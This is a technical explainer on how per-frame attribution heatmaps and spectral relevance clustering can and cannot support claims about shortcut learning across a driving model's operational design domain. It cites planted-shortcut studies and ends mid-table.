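# Aggregating per-frame explanations into claims about a driving model's whole operational design domain

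## What one explained frame says and what a claim about the whole domain requires

An automated driving system uses machine-learned models to turn sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. Most of these models are deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of numerical parameters that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. No one specifies the rule that the trained network follows, and inspecting the parameters does not reveal it. End-to-end driving, in which one network maps sensor input directly to control commands, makes this problem harder. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) point out in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers can trace an error to its origin more easily in a system with separate components for perception, planning and control than in an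 end-to-end system.

Explanation methods give an account of what drove a model's output, and many of them work on one input at a time. A safety argument has to cover all the roads, weather and traffic for which the manufacturer designed the system. Explanations of many single camera frames from test drives can together support some claims about that whole range of conditions, but not others.

### Local and global explanations

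*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a review by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), sorts explanations by scope. A local explanation applies to one input, a cohort explanation to a group of inputs, and a global explanation to the entire model. For a driving model, an input is usually a camera frame or a traffic scene. Aggregated explanations are local explanations that an analyst averages, clusters or otherwise studies together. They are cohort explanations, because they describe the frames that went into them. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), found few global explanations in the driving literature of the time and suggested that this was because the field was young.

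In a linear model, each feature carries the same weight for every input, so explaining one output explains them all. This is not true of nonlinear models. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with classifiers that separate species of iris. The linear classifier used sepal width for every flower, while the nonlinear one used combinations of sepal width and length that changed from flower to flower. The paper's deep network for photographs recognized some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. When the explanations were averaged over all ships, the most important region was the center of the image. That is correct as an average, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from it about how the network recognizes a ship.

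### How attribution works

An attribution is a local explanation that gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. If the features are pixels, the scores can form a heatmap over the image. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced a widely used method, layer-wise relevance propagation, for image classifiers. The method treats the output value as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it backward through the network, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the pixels.

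The rule for each step is proportional sharing. Suppose unit $i$ sent the amount $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ when the network computed its output (the activation of $i$ times the weight of the connection). On the way back, unit $j$ hands its relevance $R_j$ down to its inputs in the same proportions, and each unit adds up what it receives:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_h z_{hj}} R_j$$

A small example network has the layout that Bach and colleagues use, with three inputs (A, B, C), three middle units (P, Q, R) and one output, but its numbers are made up. The output is 10, of which P supplied 6, Q 3 and R 1, and these amounts are the relevances of the three units. P received 2 from A and 1 from B, so its 6 splits into 4 for A and 2 for B. Q received 1 from each input, so its 3 splits into 1 for each. R received 3 from B and −1 from C, a total of 2, so its 1 splits into 1.5 for B and −0.5 for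 C. Input A ends with 5, B with 4.5 and C with 0.5, which sum to the output of 10. C scores low because it raised the output through Q but lowered it through R.

A pixel's score is positive if the pixel is evidence for the output and negative if it is evidence against it. Because the scores are additive, an analyst can sum them over a region to state how much of a braking command is attributed to a pedestrian and how much to the road surface. Relevance propagation divides the output itself among the pixels, whereas the older sensitivity analysis uses gradients to find the pixels whose alteration would change the output most.

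The scores can sum to the output and still be wrong. Giving every pixel an equal share of the output would also satisfy the sum, but it would reveal nothing. Bach and colleagues warn that a decomposition with the correct total is neither unique nor certain to be meaningful, and they construct one for a simple classifier in which every input gets the same sign as the output, as if no part of the image counted against the verdict. The sharing rule also varies with the type of unit and its place in the network, and new architectures need new rules. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) supplies some for residual networks, in which signals can skip layers. A heatmap therefore depends partly on the analyst's choices. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model actually computes. Kuznietsov and colleagues caution against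 treating importance as causality, because one can often alter supposedly important features without affecting the output. To test whether a feature affects the output, an analyst can change it in the input and run the model again.

### Right answers from the wrong cue

In the best-known find of this kind, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics of small image patches. Both recognized horses in the test images with high accuracy. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap concentrated on the lower left corner, where a tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, which users of this popular benchmark had overlooked.

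The researchers then cut the tag out of horse images, which considerably lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for horse but barely changed the network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from car to horse. Psychologists call this Clever Hans behavior, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. In machine learning, the term means that a model produces right outputs by relying on a shortcut, a cue that only happens to accompany the right answer in the data. Accuracy on test images doesn't reveal the shortcut if those images contain the same coincidence.

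A driving model can pick up shortcuts in the same way. In an invented example used from here on, a planner (the part of the system that chooses path and speed) takes in camera frames and should slow the car for pedestrians in the road. In its training data, most of these pedestrians were on marked crossings, so the planner may be reacting to the crossing paint. If it is, it will brake properly at crossings but may fail to brake for someone who steps out between parked cars. Engineers test the planner on 200 drives of 1,000 frames each and compute an attribution for every one of the 200,000 frames.

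Careful human drivers also slow down near crossings, so using paint as a cue is not in itself a fault. Here, the planner "relies on paint" in a frame with a pedestrian only if it slows, but would no longer slow if an editor removed the paint and left the pedestrian in place. A heatmap with most of its relevance on the stripes suggests such reliance, and editing the frame tests for it. The edit needs a control, such as retouching an equal area of plain asphalt, because a network may react to the retouching itself.

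### The domain and the drives

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather, light and traffic, in which an automated driving system is designed to work. It is now a matter for regulators as well as engineers. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the domain by its geographic limits, roadway characteristics, weather, lighting and other road users, according to a March summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

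Test drives are a sample from this domain, and the mix of conditions in the sample affects any figure that engineers compute from it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows this with a toy classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs, and 90.7% at the actual ratio in Germany, roughly four cats to three dogs. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) follows an international standard in separating the ODD from the target operational domain, the real-world conditions that the vehicle may encounter. Engineers have only limited data for estimating how often each of those conditions occurs, so the right mix for driving is uncertain.

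### Existence, frequency and absence

Engineers might use a set of explained frames to support any of three claims about a cue, and the same frames bear very differently on each. An existence claim is that the model uses the cue somewhere in the domain. A frequency claim is that it uses the cue in at most a stated share of driving. An absence claim is that it never uses the cue anywhere in the domain.

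| Claim | In the example | One confirmed case | Only clean frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The planner relies on paint in some frame | Proves it | Leave it open |
| Frequency | It does so in at most 1 frame in 1,000 | Does not settle it | Support it, given a suitable sample |
| Absence | It never does so | Refutes it | Never prove it |

The existence claim is the easiest to establish. If a single recorded frame from inside the domain passes the editing test, the planner relies on paint somewhere in the domain, and the absence claim is false. The other 199,999 frames cannot change either conclusion. The engineers need no theory of sampling, and it does not matter how they found the frame. Lapuschkin and colleagues were in the same position with the horse photographs.

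To support a claim about frequency, the engineers have to know how the frames were sampled and state which set of frames the proportion refers to. Suppose pedestrians stand at marked crossings in 1 frame in 1,000, and the planner relies on paint in half of those. Its rate over all driving is then 1 frame in 2,000, well within the limit in the table, but its rate in frames with pedestrians at marked crossings is one half. Frames without a crossing automatically count as clean, but they provide no evidence of how the planner treats crossings. Neighboring frames of a drive also show nearly the same scene, so 200,000 frames provide fewer than 200,000 separate observations. Engineers need sampling statistics to work out how many drives a given limit requires.

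Counting frames cannot establish that a planner never relies on paint. A, which never does, and B, which does so only when low sun strikes wet asphalt, could be two such planners. If none of the 200 drives met that condition, A and B can carry out identical computations on every recorded frame, and then any attribution method produces identical heatmaps for both. Another thousand drives in other conditions would not help. Drives in low sun on wet asphalt would expose B, but there are endless possible planners that rely on paint only in some other condition that nobody has driven. Even good sampling can miss reliance that is rare. If a planner relies on paint in one frame in a million, the expected number of such frames among 200,000 is 0.2, so the drives will probably include none.

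Concluding from clean frames that a problem is absent across the whole domain therefore requires a reason, beyond the frames themselves, to think that the model works the same way in conditions outside the sample. For a linear model this follows from the mathematics, but anyone making the claim about a deep network has to argue for it.

### The links between frames and the domain

A confirmed shortcut needs only one explanation that pointed the right way and one person who followed it up. Reasoning from clean frames to the domain, even to a modest frequency claim, runs through more links, and a break in any of them can leave the conclusion unsupported:

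- A faithful explanation. If the method assigns to the pedestrian relevance that belongs to the paint, every frame will look clean.
- A reader who notices. The deep network that did well in the horse comparison turned out to classify aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which engineers had added only to make the pictures square. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed it. It came to light when they clustered the heatmaps by a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis.
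- A representative sample. Conditions have to appear in the test drives about as often as in real operation, or the engineers have to reweight the results.
- A covered domain. A representative sample can still contain no instance of a rare condition, so coverage is a separate demand. Engineers usually describe a domain by a taxonomy of conditions, and *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) calls the completeness of test cases derived in this way "theoretical".
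- An unchanged model. Training alters what a network relies on. When Lapuschkin and colleagues followed networks learning the video game Breakout, relevance went first to the ball, then increasingly to the paddle, and late in training to the corners where the networks had learned to tunnel through the wall. Explanations of last month's planner are evidence about last month's planner, and a retrained version needs its own.

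## Clustering attributions across a dataset with spectral relevance analysis

At ten seconds per heatmap, a reader would need about 555 hours to look through all 200,000 frames from the example drives, and could still miss a pattern that appears in only a few of them. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) reduces this work by sorting the heatmaps into groups, so that a person can look at a few from each. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in their study of the horse photographs. They expected heatmaps to form separate groups when a model reaches the same output in different ways on different images. Each group then suggests a decision strategy, a recurring way in which the model reaches its output.

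### The procedure

The analyst works through five steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image under study. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation and analyzed one class at a time, such as all the horse images in the test set.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small size. They added up the relevance in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, which turned every heatmap into a list of 400 numbers. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave much the same results.
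3. Build a graph in which each heatmap is a point and links join similar heatmaps.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes this graph, the graph Laplacian, and look for a gap between them. The position of the gap suggests the number of clusters.
5. Assign each heatmap to a cluster and show the clusters to a person, who judges whether each strategy is legitimate.

The analyst can choose how to measure similarity. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the Gaussian version for two heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

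$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Identical heatmaps have a similarity of 1, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls toward 0 as the distance between heatmaps grows. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a simpler rule, which links two heatmaps with weight 1 if either is among the $k$ nearest neighbors of the other and leaves them unlinked otherwise. They set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of heatmaps. Weighting the links by distance hardly changed their results.

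Let $W$ be the matrix of all link weights $w_{ij}$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds the total weight of each heatmap's links, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$. The graph Laplacian is

$$L = D - W$$

Analysts often rescale the graph Laplacian by the totals in $D$. Delzer and Bender use $I - D^{-1}W$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Lapuschkin and colleagues use a symmetric variant that lets them compare classes with different numbers of images.

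### Why a gap suggests a number of clusters

Suppose the analyst gives each heatmap $i$ a number $v_i$. The Laplacian then measures how much these numbers differ across the links:

$$v^\top L v = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2$$

The sum is small if strongly linked heatmaps have nearly equal numbers. Each eigenvector of $L$, scaled to length 1, assigns a number to every heatmap, and its eigenvalue is the resulting sum. The eigenvectors are at right angles to each other. One eigenvalue is always 0, because all the differences vanish when every heatmap has the same number. If the graph consists of two pieces with no links between them, each piece can have its own number and the sum is still 0, so there are two zero eigenvalues. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces.

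The example planner slows for a pedestrian in four frames. We reduce each frame's heatmap to two numbers, the share of relevance on the pedestrian and the share on the crossing paint. Frames A and B have (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), while C and D have (0.2, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.9). With $\sigma = 0.3$, the similarity is 0.89 within each pair and at most 0.02 between frames of different pairs, which is a cleaner separation than real heatmaps usually show.

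The eigenvalues are 0, 0.03, 1.80 and 1.81. The eigenvector for 0.03 has positive values for A and B and negative values for C and D. Its eigenvalue is small because only weak links join frames whose values differ much. Each remaining eigenvector has clearly different values for A and B, or for C and D, and the strong link within that pair makes the sum large. The jump from 0.03 to 1.80, after the second eigenvalue, suggests two clusters.

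The gap depends on the data and on the analyst's settings:

| Frames | $\sigma$ | Eigenvalues | Clusters suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.3 | 0, 0.03, 1.80, 1.81 | Two, clearly |
| A, B, C, D and a mixed frame (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0, 0.29, 1.28, 2.08, 2.13 | Two, barely |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 0, 2.41, 3.21, 3.24 | One |

The mixed frame connects the two pairs, so the gap after the second eigenvalue is only slightly larger than the gap after the third. With $\sigma = 1$, even A and D have a similarity of 0.53, and the two strategies merge into one cluster. Lapuschkin and colleagues show the effect of overlap using points drawn from four bell curves. Narrow curves produce four eigenvalues of exactly zero, and somewhat wider curves still leave a clear gap, but no distinct gap remains once the curves overlap considerably.

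### Horses, boats and aeroplanes

For the PASCAL VOC horse images, the eigenvalues of the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies in the clusters: detecting a horse and rider, hurdles and other surroundings of competitive riding, the source tag in portrait images, and the source tag in landscape images. The tag probably accounts for two clusters because its shape and position differ between portrait and landscape images once both are put on the same grid.

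Neither clustering the photographs nor clustering the deep network's heatmaps separated these groups. In both cases the largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first, which suggests a single cluster. A tag that covers few pixels has little effect on how similar two photographs look, but it can dominate the heatmap of a model that uses it.

The researchers already knew of the tag from inspecting single heatmaps. As a control in their cut-and-paste checks, they placed a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier reported a horse only after they added the tag, so the meadow alone was not the cause.

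On horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision (a score that rewards ranking horse images above all others) of 80.5%, close to the deep network's 81.6%. Breaking the scores down by image content shows that both models did better on horse images with hurdles, which could have misled the researchers into thinking that both used the hurdles. The heatmaps show that only the Fisher vector classifier did. The deep network responded to the jumping horses and their riders, which appear in the same images. In the boat class, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the water and treated the boats as evidence against a boat because they covered the water.

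The aeroplane class is better evidence for the method, because clustering exposed the deep network's use of the border padding. The researchers had padded each photograph by copying its border pixels outward, which produces smooth blue bands when the photograph shows a plane in a clear sky. A small cluster of aeroplane heatmaps had strong relevance on the top and bottom borders.

To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the images square in other ways. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it the most, and sky-blue bands lowered it much less than bands of a random color. On other photographs, bands of a suitable uniform color raised the aeroplane score, more so along the top and bottom than along the sides. These results are consistent with the network treating smooth bands above and below the picture as evidence of an aeroplane.

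The network still based its aeroplane outputs mainly on the planes, though, with the bands as a contributing cue. A changed score is also weaker evidence than a change in what the car does, which the editing test for the example planner requires.

### Ranking a thousand classes

An analyst can inspect the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but this is impractical for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended the method with a separability score that ranks the classes, so an analyst can start with the most suspicious ones.

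The eigenvectors supply each heatmap with a short list of coordinates that places it close to similar heatmaps. Anders and colleagues divided these points into clusters in several ways. For each clustering $C$ they computed a score $R(C)$, which is high when the cluster centers are far apart compared with the spread inside the clusters. A class's separability score $\tau$ is the average over the set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings:

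$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

For example, suppose one cluster has points at 1 and 2 on a line and the other has points at 8 and 9. Each center is 3.5 from the overall mean, so the squared distances sum to 24.5. The squared distances of the points from their own centers sum to 1, so the ratio is 24.5. If the clusters are instead {1, 4} and {6, 9}, the sums are 12.5 and 9, and the ratio is about 1.4.

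The laptop class had a very high score. It contained a large cluster of nearly identical pictures of the same laptop, taken from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns on the lid. Other suspicious clusters contained pictures of garbage trucks with a watermark, pictures of cartons with Chinese characters across them, and pictures of stoles that included mannequin heads.

To test the ranking, Anders and colleagues looked for suspicious cues in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 chosen at random. The score predicted well which of the highest-scoring classes contained such a cue. It did little better than chance in the other two groups, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained one. The researchers judged by eye which cues were suspicious, so the test measures how well the score agrees with human judgment, not with what the network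 computes.

They also pasted some of the cues into every validation image. Accuracy collapsed when they added a jigsaw pattern from the jigsaw puzzle class, but the garbage-truck watermark had little effect, even though the heatmaps had highlighted it. The ranking saves a person from searching all 1,000 classes, but finding out how much a cue matters requires editing the images.

### From pixel maps to internal concepts

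Pixel heatmaps show where relevance lies but not why. If a network responds to both the color and the texture of a road surface, the two cues occupy the same pixels. Delzer and Bender recommend clustering attributions to units deeper in the network, where overlapping cues are often easier to separate. The best depth varies. When Anders and colleagues compared layers, the laptop pictures separated best at the input and the swimming trunks class at an intermediate layer, where one cluster consisted of bare male upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but are not part of them.

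Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, look for the concepts directly. At a chosen layer, an input produces a list of activations $a$, and an attribution method assigns unit $j$ a relevance $R_j$. Dividing this relevance by the activation gives $c_j = R_j / a_j$, which expresses how the output responds to the unit. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of activations, and each direction is a weighted combination of units. If the columns of a matrix $U_k$ hold the directions of subspace $k$, its relevance is

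$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

Suppose a layer has two units with activations 2 and 1 and relevances 4 and 3, so that $c = (2, 3)$. The direction in which both units rise together, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, has relevance $(3/\sqrt{2})(5/\sqrt{2}) = 7.5$. The direction in which one rises as the other falls, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, has relevance $(1/\sqrt{2})(-1/\sqrt{2}) = -0.5$. These add up to 7, as the original relevances did, but nearly all the evidence for the output now lies along one direction.

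The paper describes two ways to choose the directions. Principal relevant component analysis finds the subspace with the highest average relevance over a set of images. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis divides the whole space into several subspaces, favoring divisions in which each subspace is highly relevant on some images and no single one has most of the relevance. For a network's basketball class, it produced four subspaces that matched the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. An analyst can draw a separate heatmap for each subspace.

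Chormai and colleagues compared this method with spectral relevance analysis on the Chinese watermark in the carton class. They measured how well each method separated images with the watermark from images without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of four subspaces scored 0.909, and the best of four clusters scored 0.842. They then added watermarks to a quarter of the images from four classes that the network tended to confuse with cartons. Accuracy over cartons and these four classes fell from about 82% to 76%, and subtracting the watermark subspace's excess relevance from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points. The subspace therefore captured some of the watermark's effect on the output.

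The result is promising, but it comes from one cue in one class of one network. The analyst still has to choose the layer and the number of subspaces, and look at examples to decide what each subspace represents. The watermark subspace also contained some evidence unrelated to the watermark. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of internal features, are another way to move from pixels to concepts.

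### What a cluster is evidence for

If a cluster of the planner's heatmaps shows relevance concentrated on the paint at crossings, the engineers know which frames to edit. One frame that passes the editing test is then enough to prove the existence claim.

Before such a test, the cluster is only a candidate. The garbage-truck cluster highlighted a cue with little effect on accuracy, and the laptop cluster formed because the collection contained near copies. In the swimming trunks class, the two most prominent clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks, and the cluster of upper bodies ranked third of 32. Anders and colleagues conclude that a person still has to make the final decision.

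Cluster sizes also do not show how often the planner relies on a feature. A cluster that holds 5% of the heatmaps may include frames in which the planner would have slowed without the paint, and frames in which it does rely on paint may be in other clusters. Engineers would have to edit a random sample of frames from every cluster to estimate the rate for the recorded frames, and they would still have to relate those frames to real driving.

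Delzer and Bender overstate what the method can do when they write that, with enough domain knowledge, it can identify "all distinct decision-making strategies learned by the model". If a shortcut affects every frame with a pedestrian, all the heatmaps may look alike and form one cluster, with no gap in the eigenvalues to prompt a closer look. A person who inspected that cluster anyway could still spot the shortcut.

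A rare shortcut is also hard to find. A nearest-neighbor graph links each heatmap to $k$ others. With 200,000 heatmaps, $k$ is about 12, so a group of 12 or fewer must link to heatmaps outside it and can't form a separate component.

The method can miss a shortcut that is neither universal nor rare. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks, one for each handwritten digit, and each time colored a fifth of that digit's training images. The network for the digit 8 often mistook other colored digits for an 8, which suggests that it had learned the color, but its separability score was close to zero. Delzer and Bender also report that the method struggles with complex cues and severely unbalanced data. Finding no suspicious cluster therefore cannot support a claim that the model uses no shortcut, even on the recorded drives.

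The analyst's choices add to the uncertainty. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that results for their photographs were stable across grid sizes and link weights. But one of the Fisher vector classifier's cues for aeroplanes, a plain background in the upper part of the image, was much easier to see when they plotted the heatmaps as points in two dimensions than in the eigenvalues. Engineers relying on a cluster should check that it survives reasonable changes to the layer, the similarity measure and the number of clusters. A shortcut that appears under only one setting can still be real, and an editing test can confirm it.

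### Applying the method to driving data

Researchers have used related clustering on failure images from automotive networks, but recorded drives pose problems that separate photographs do not. The closest case in Lapuschkin and colleagues is an analysis of neural networks that play two Atari games, reacting to a stream of frames much as a planner does. They recorded about 95 seconds of each game, and the clusters of heatmaps largely followed the phases of play. In Breakout, one large cluster covered the early game, and a small one covered the end, when the ball was above the wall of bricks. Clustering the raw game frames instead produced many more small clusters, mostly of frames close together in time.

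An image classifier has one score per class, so the analyst knows which score to explain and which images to compare. A planner outputs continuous values, such as speed or steering angle. Relevance scores add up to the output, so they add up to zero when the steering angle is zero. If a parked truck on one side and an oncoming car on the other keep the vehicle going straight, their contributions can both be large and still cancel.

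It may be more useful to explain a difference, such as planned speed minus current speed, and to replace classes with bands such as gentle and hard braking. The Atari networks have a similar problem, even though they choose among a few separate actions. The expected scores of the possible actions usually differ very little, so a heatmap for the chosen action may mainly reflect how well the game is going.

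Any method that compares heatmaps cell by cell has trouble with cues that move across the frame. The source tag was easy to find because it stayed near the edge of the picture. Crossing paint first appears small and far away, then grows and moves down the frame as the car approaches. If all the relevance in two frames lies on the paint but falls in different grid cells, the heatmaps are as far apart as if the planner had used two different cues. The same effect appears in the pinball recording, where the heatmaps formed two clusters, one with the ball high and one with it low, while the network was repeatedly sending the ball through one part of the table.

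Pixel-based clustering should therefore work best for cues that stay in one place, such as a lens smudge or a time stamp. Relevant subspaces are better suited to moving cues, because the same internal direction can respond to paint in different parts of the frame. Chormai and colleagues expect the subspaces' advantage over spectral relevance analysis to grow when a cue changes position, but their watermark comparison did not test this.

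Neighboring frames of a drive are near copies and can form their own clusters, as the laptop pictures did. Suppose the test drives contain 200 frames with a pedestrian at a marked crossing, 20 from each of ten encounters. With 200 heatmaps, $k$ is about 5, and a frame's five nearest neighbors will often be from the same encounter as the frame. The graph can then break into ten pieces, with ten zero eigenvalues, even if the planner treats every pedestrian the same way.

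To avoid this, engineers can allow links only between frames from different drives, so that a cluster shows a pattern that recurs across drives. They can also keep one frame from each encounter. In this example that leaves ten heatmaps, which are too few to cluster, but a person can examine them one by one.

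## Experiments with planted shortcuts

If engineers search their recorded drives and find no shortcut, either the planner uses none or the search missed one. To measure how often a search misses, researchers plant a shortcut. They add a cue to the training images of one class, train a network and confirm that its output follows the cue. Then they check whether explanations reveal the shortcut. From such experiments they can estimate detection sensitivity, the probability that the explanation procedure, including its human reader, flags a shortcut on inputs where the model uses it. They can also measure how often the procedure raises a false alarm by running it on a network without the shortcut.

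### How many rare images clustering recovers

In their April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender tested spectral relevance analysis on five image collections, each with two classes and one shortcut. Squares contains synthetic images whose class depends on the brightness of a small red square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. Two collections use portraits of celebrities. In one, the network classifies people as smiling or not, and the shortcut is the opacity of an added watermark. In the other, it classifies them as blond or not, and the shortcut is gender. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals, whose images differ in color cast. In Follicles, the network classifies ovarian follicles by maturity, which depends on their layers of cells but correlates with their size.

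Follicles kept its natural mix of images. For each of the others, Delzer and Bender drew 1,000 images in a symmetric and an asymmetric version. For the example planner, suppose 500 frames show a pedestrian in the road and 500 don't. In both versions, 490 of the pedestrian frames contain crossing paint and 10 don't. Paint also appears in 10 of the other frames in the symmetric version and in 250 of them in the asymmetric version. The groups of 10 break the usual pairing, so a planner that relies on paint will tend to get them wrong. Each group of 10 provides 8 images for training and 2 for validation.

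The networks learned the shortcuts to different degrees. On new images, accuracy in the worst group was 1.8% for symmetric Squares and 38.2% for the symmetric version with blond hair and gender.

Delzer and Bender then compared the group labels from clustering with the true ones. They report what share of each group found by clustering was correct. Multiplying that share by the size of the group gives the number of rare images that clustering recovered:

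| Collection and shortcut | Version | Rare images recovered | Correct share of the group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | Symmetric | 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 | 100% and 82% |
| Squares, background brightness | Asymmetric | 9 of 10 | 100% |
| Smiling, watermark opacity | Symmetric | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 20% and 58% |
| Smiling, watermark opacity | Asymmetric | No usable labels | – |
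| Blond hair, gender | Both | No usable labels | – |
| Camelyon17, color cast | Symmetric | 8 of 10 in one class, no usable labels in the other | 73% |
| Camelyon17, color cast | Asymmetric | 9 of 10 | 82% |
| Follicles, size | As collected | 70 of 125 and 92 of 114 | 76% and 63% |

The paper gives conflicting group sizes for Follicles, so the last row is less certain. The rare groups in the other collections contain 120 images. Clustering produced usable labels for groups containing 70 of these images, and it recovered 58 of the 70 (83%). Counting the other groups as zero recovered lowers the figure to 48% of all 120.

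These percentages are only a rough guide to detection sensitivity. Delzer and Bender knew each shortcut in advance and tried many settings to find clusters that matched it. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce some of the results. The percentages also measure how well the clusters sort images, but an engineer who only wants to discover the watermark might recognize it from six examples.

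### Complex cues and small groups

Clustering works if images with the same cue have similar heatmaps that differ from those of other images. Background brightness meets this condition, but gender does not, because a network can infer it from a beard, makeup, hairstyle or chin shape, and each puts relevance in a different part of the image. The network also relied less on gender than on background brightness, which may have left a weaker pattern to find.

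The poor result for the watermark surprised Delzer and Bender, since the source tag on the horse photographs had been the main example of the method's success. The tag was either present or absent, whereas every portrait had a watermark and only its opacity varied, along a continuous scale. Some heatmaps that were easy to read also clustered badly, while visually poor ones from Squares clustered well.

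Ten images may be too varied to form a pattern of their own. Automatic clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels, possibly because the groups differed so much in size, so Delzer and Bender had to outline the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. Something besides imbalance also made labeling difficult, since one class in asymmetric Camelyon17 was split evenly between the two hospitals and its labels were still only 71% and 65% correct. Guessing would get about half right.

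Accidental patterns can also obscure the shortcut the analyst is looking for. In the symmetric version of Camelyon17, a few images, all in one class, had a black bar across them, and these stood out more than the images with the unusual color cast. The blond-hair portraits often grouped by background color instead of gender.

### Choosing a corrected model with two validation images

Engineers who find a shortcut will want to remove it and check that the removal worked. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods, four of which need labels for the cue. For those four, they chose among candidate models by accuracy averaged over the groups in the validation images. When a rare group has only two images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

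Suppose a candidate model is right on 30% of such images. It gets both validation images right with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the engineers try 20 equally poor candidates whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets a perfect score is

$$1 - (1 - 0.09)^{20} \approx 0.85$$

An extensive search can therefore pick a model that scored well on the validation images by chance. For one method on the asymmetric blond-hair images, validation accuracy was highest with a correction right after the first layer of the network, while accuracy on new images was highest with a correction at the sixth. Mislabeled validation images make the selection even less reliable. On the smiling portraits, another method reached an average group accuracy of 68.7% with true labels and 57.0% with labels from clustering. Yet one of the top 20 candidates under the clustering labels would have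 done about as well as the best model under the true labels.

The most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, does not use group labels. It edits an image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher checks whether the correct label has changed too. If only the cue changed, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. It performed best on six of the nine dataset versions. On the asymmetric blond-hair images, for which clustering found no usable groups, it raised average group accuracy from 76.2% to 87.2%. The teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, and engineers cannot expect to have such a reliable teacher for an unknown shortcut. Even with this teacher, the method made no difference on asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

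### When no one has named the cue

Engineers searching a planner for unknown shortcuts have a harder task than researchers who planted the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case of unknown shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For example, the network sorted hand X-rays into five stages of bone age, and they added a hospital tag to the pre-puberty images. They repeated the experiment with a striped pattern and with a blurred background.

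They confirmed each shortcut with a score that works like the editing test for the planner. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the network gives to image $x$, let $x + c$ be the same image with the cue added, and let $j$ be the class that the cue accompanied in training. The score is

$$P\big(f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

or the probability that adding the cue moves an image from another class into class $j$. Networks above 0.85 counted as using the shortcut. Clean networks had to stay below 0.1 for every cue and class.

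Adebayo and colleagues then compared heatmaps with an ideal one that marks only the cue. They used a similarity index on which identical images score 1, and they treated values from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. The first number in each cell below is for the network that used the tag, and the second is for a clean network given the same tagged images:

| Attribution method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
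|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
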